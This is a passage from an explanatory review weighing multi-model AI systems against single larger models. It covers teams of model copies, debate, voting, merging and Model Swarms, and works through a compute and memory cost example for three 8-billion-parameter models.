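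Much of the range comes from differences between tasks. In financial analysis, a coordinator assigned one copy of the model to read the news, another to read company filings and a third to assess operations. Average success rose from 34.9% with a single model to 63.1% with the team. In a planning task from the game Minecraft, the single model looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. The team divided this into research, checking the inventory and crafting, although the recipe was instantly available and every copy could see the inventory. Success fell from 56.8% to between 17.0% and 34.6%, depending on how the team was organized. In software repair, every kind of team did slightly worse than one model.

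Kim and colleagues suggest that teams stop helping once a single model succeeds about 45% of the time. This threshold fits the results for finance, planning and software repair, but it fits less well for office and command-line tasks. The single model succeeded on 62.9% of office tasks, and one type of team still gained 5.6%. On command-line tasks, the single model succeeded only 34.4% of the time, but one type of team lost 19.2%. Whether the work divides into independent parts seems to be a better guide to whether a team will help. The software-repair and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so small differences on them are unreliable.

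Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single model the same maximum number of steps, but the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. An average change near zero is therefore a poor result for the teams. Tran and Kiela tested newer models, using several generations of Gemini without a token limit, and found that the single model still matched or slightly outperformed the sequential team.

### The defence of combining models

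Researchers who favour composed systems can fairly object that most of these teams were copies of one model, which share the same gaps. MoCo's more varied pools scored higher, although differences in quality could also explain that. The two studies of copies show that dividing work between identical models often wastes computation, but they provide little evidence about pools whose members have different gaps. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* does test different models, and there the benefit depended on having members of similar quality or a way to choose the right one.

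The equal-budget tests used for debate also don't suit every method. A merged model uses no more computation per answer than one of the models merged into it, so repeated sampling with the same computation would be limited to one sample. For Model Swarms and greedy soup, stronger baselines are fine-tuning on the same validation data and, where the merged models share an ancestor, that ancestor. Distillation also reduces the computation per answer to that of one model, but the comparison should include the extra computation used for training.

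Feng and colleagues also encourage developers to choose a method for their own models and task, since the same method can help one pool of models and harm another. This is sensible, but it makes the test harder to pass. A developer who tries 24 methods and keeps the best has selected partly for luck, and should confirm the result on questions that weren't used to make the choice. The developer should also put the same effort into the single model, trying several prompts and sampling settings.

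Some pools of models exist because an organization cannot share its data or because different communities want their own models. In these cases, accuracy per unit of computation isn't the deciding factor, though the amount of computation still matters.

### Three small models or one larger one

The following example compares three models of 8 billion parameters with single models of several sizes. It rests on these assumptions:

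- Each question has 200 tokens and each answer has 400, including any reasoning.
- A model performs two operations per parameter for every token that it reads or writes. The estimate ignores the extra work of relating distant tokens to each other.
- Nothing is stored between calls, so a model rereads its whole prompt each time.
- Each parameter takes two bytes of memory, and all the models stay loaded.

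One 8-billion-parameter model then needs 600 × 16 billion operations, or 9.6 trillion, to answer a question. In the debate, all three models answer, then each reads the three answers and revises its own. Finally, one model reads the revised answers and writes the final one. In each of the last four calls, the model reads 1,400 tokens and writes 400, so each call takes 28.8 trillion operations.

| System | Trillion operations per question | Memory for weights |
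|---|---|---|
| One 8-billion model, or three merged into one | 9.6 | 16 GB |
| Separate 8-billion router and three models | 12.8 | 64 GB |
| Three models and a vote | 28.8 | 48 GB |
| One 8-billion model sampled three times and a vote | 28.8 | 16 GB |
| Three models in a debate | 144 | 48 GB |
| One 32-billion model | 38.4 | 64 GB |
| One 70-billion model | 84 | 140 GB |

A vote among three models takes as much computation as one answer from a 24-billion-parameter model. The debate takes as much as one answer from a 120-billion-parameter model, because most of that computation goes to reading the other models' answers. Reading is much faster than writing, however, since a computer can process all the tokens of a prompt at once. If only the written tokens are counted, the debate is equivalent to a 56-billion-parameter model. The debate's main advantage is memory, since its 48 GB might fit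 on hardware that cannot hold a 70-billion-parameter model.

The right choice also depends on how much each option improves accuracy. Suppose that, compared with one small model, the vote answers four more questions in every 100 correctly and the 32-billion-parameter model answers nine more. The vote takes 1,920 trillion extra operations per 100 questions, or 480 trillion for each additional correct answer. The larger model takes 2,880 trillion extra operations, or 320 trillion for each additional correct answer, so it is the better choice even though it needs more computation in total. If it answered only five more questions correctly, the vote would be the better choice.

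Merging or searching takes computation before the finished model answers its first question. A full Model Swarms search scores 200,000 answers, which takes 1.92 million trillion operations under the same assumptions. The finished model saves 28.8 trillion operations per question compared with a 32-billion-parameter model. If the two models are equally accurate, these savings offset the search after about 67,000 questions. Model Swarms repeated the search at least 200 times to find good settings, and offsetting 200 searches would take about 13 million questions.

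The larger models in the table use all their parameters for every token, but many recent models do not. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Tran and Kiela tested, is a mixture-of-experts network that uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. It would need 60 GB of memory, more than the three small models combined, but only 3.6 trillion operations per question, less than half as many as any one of those models.
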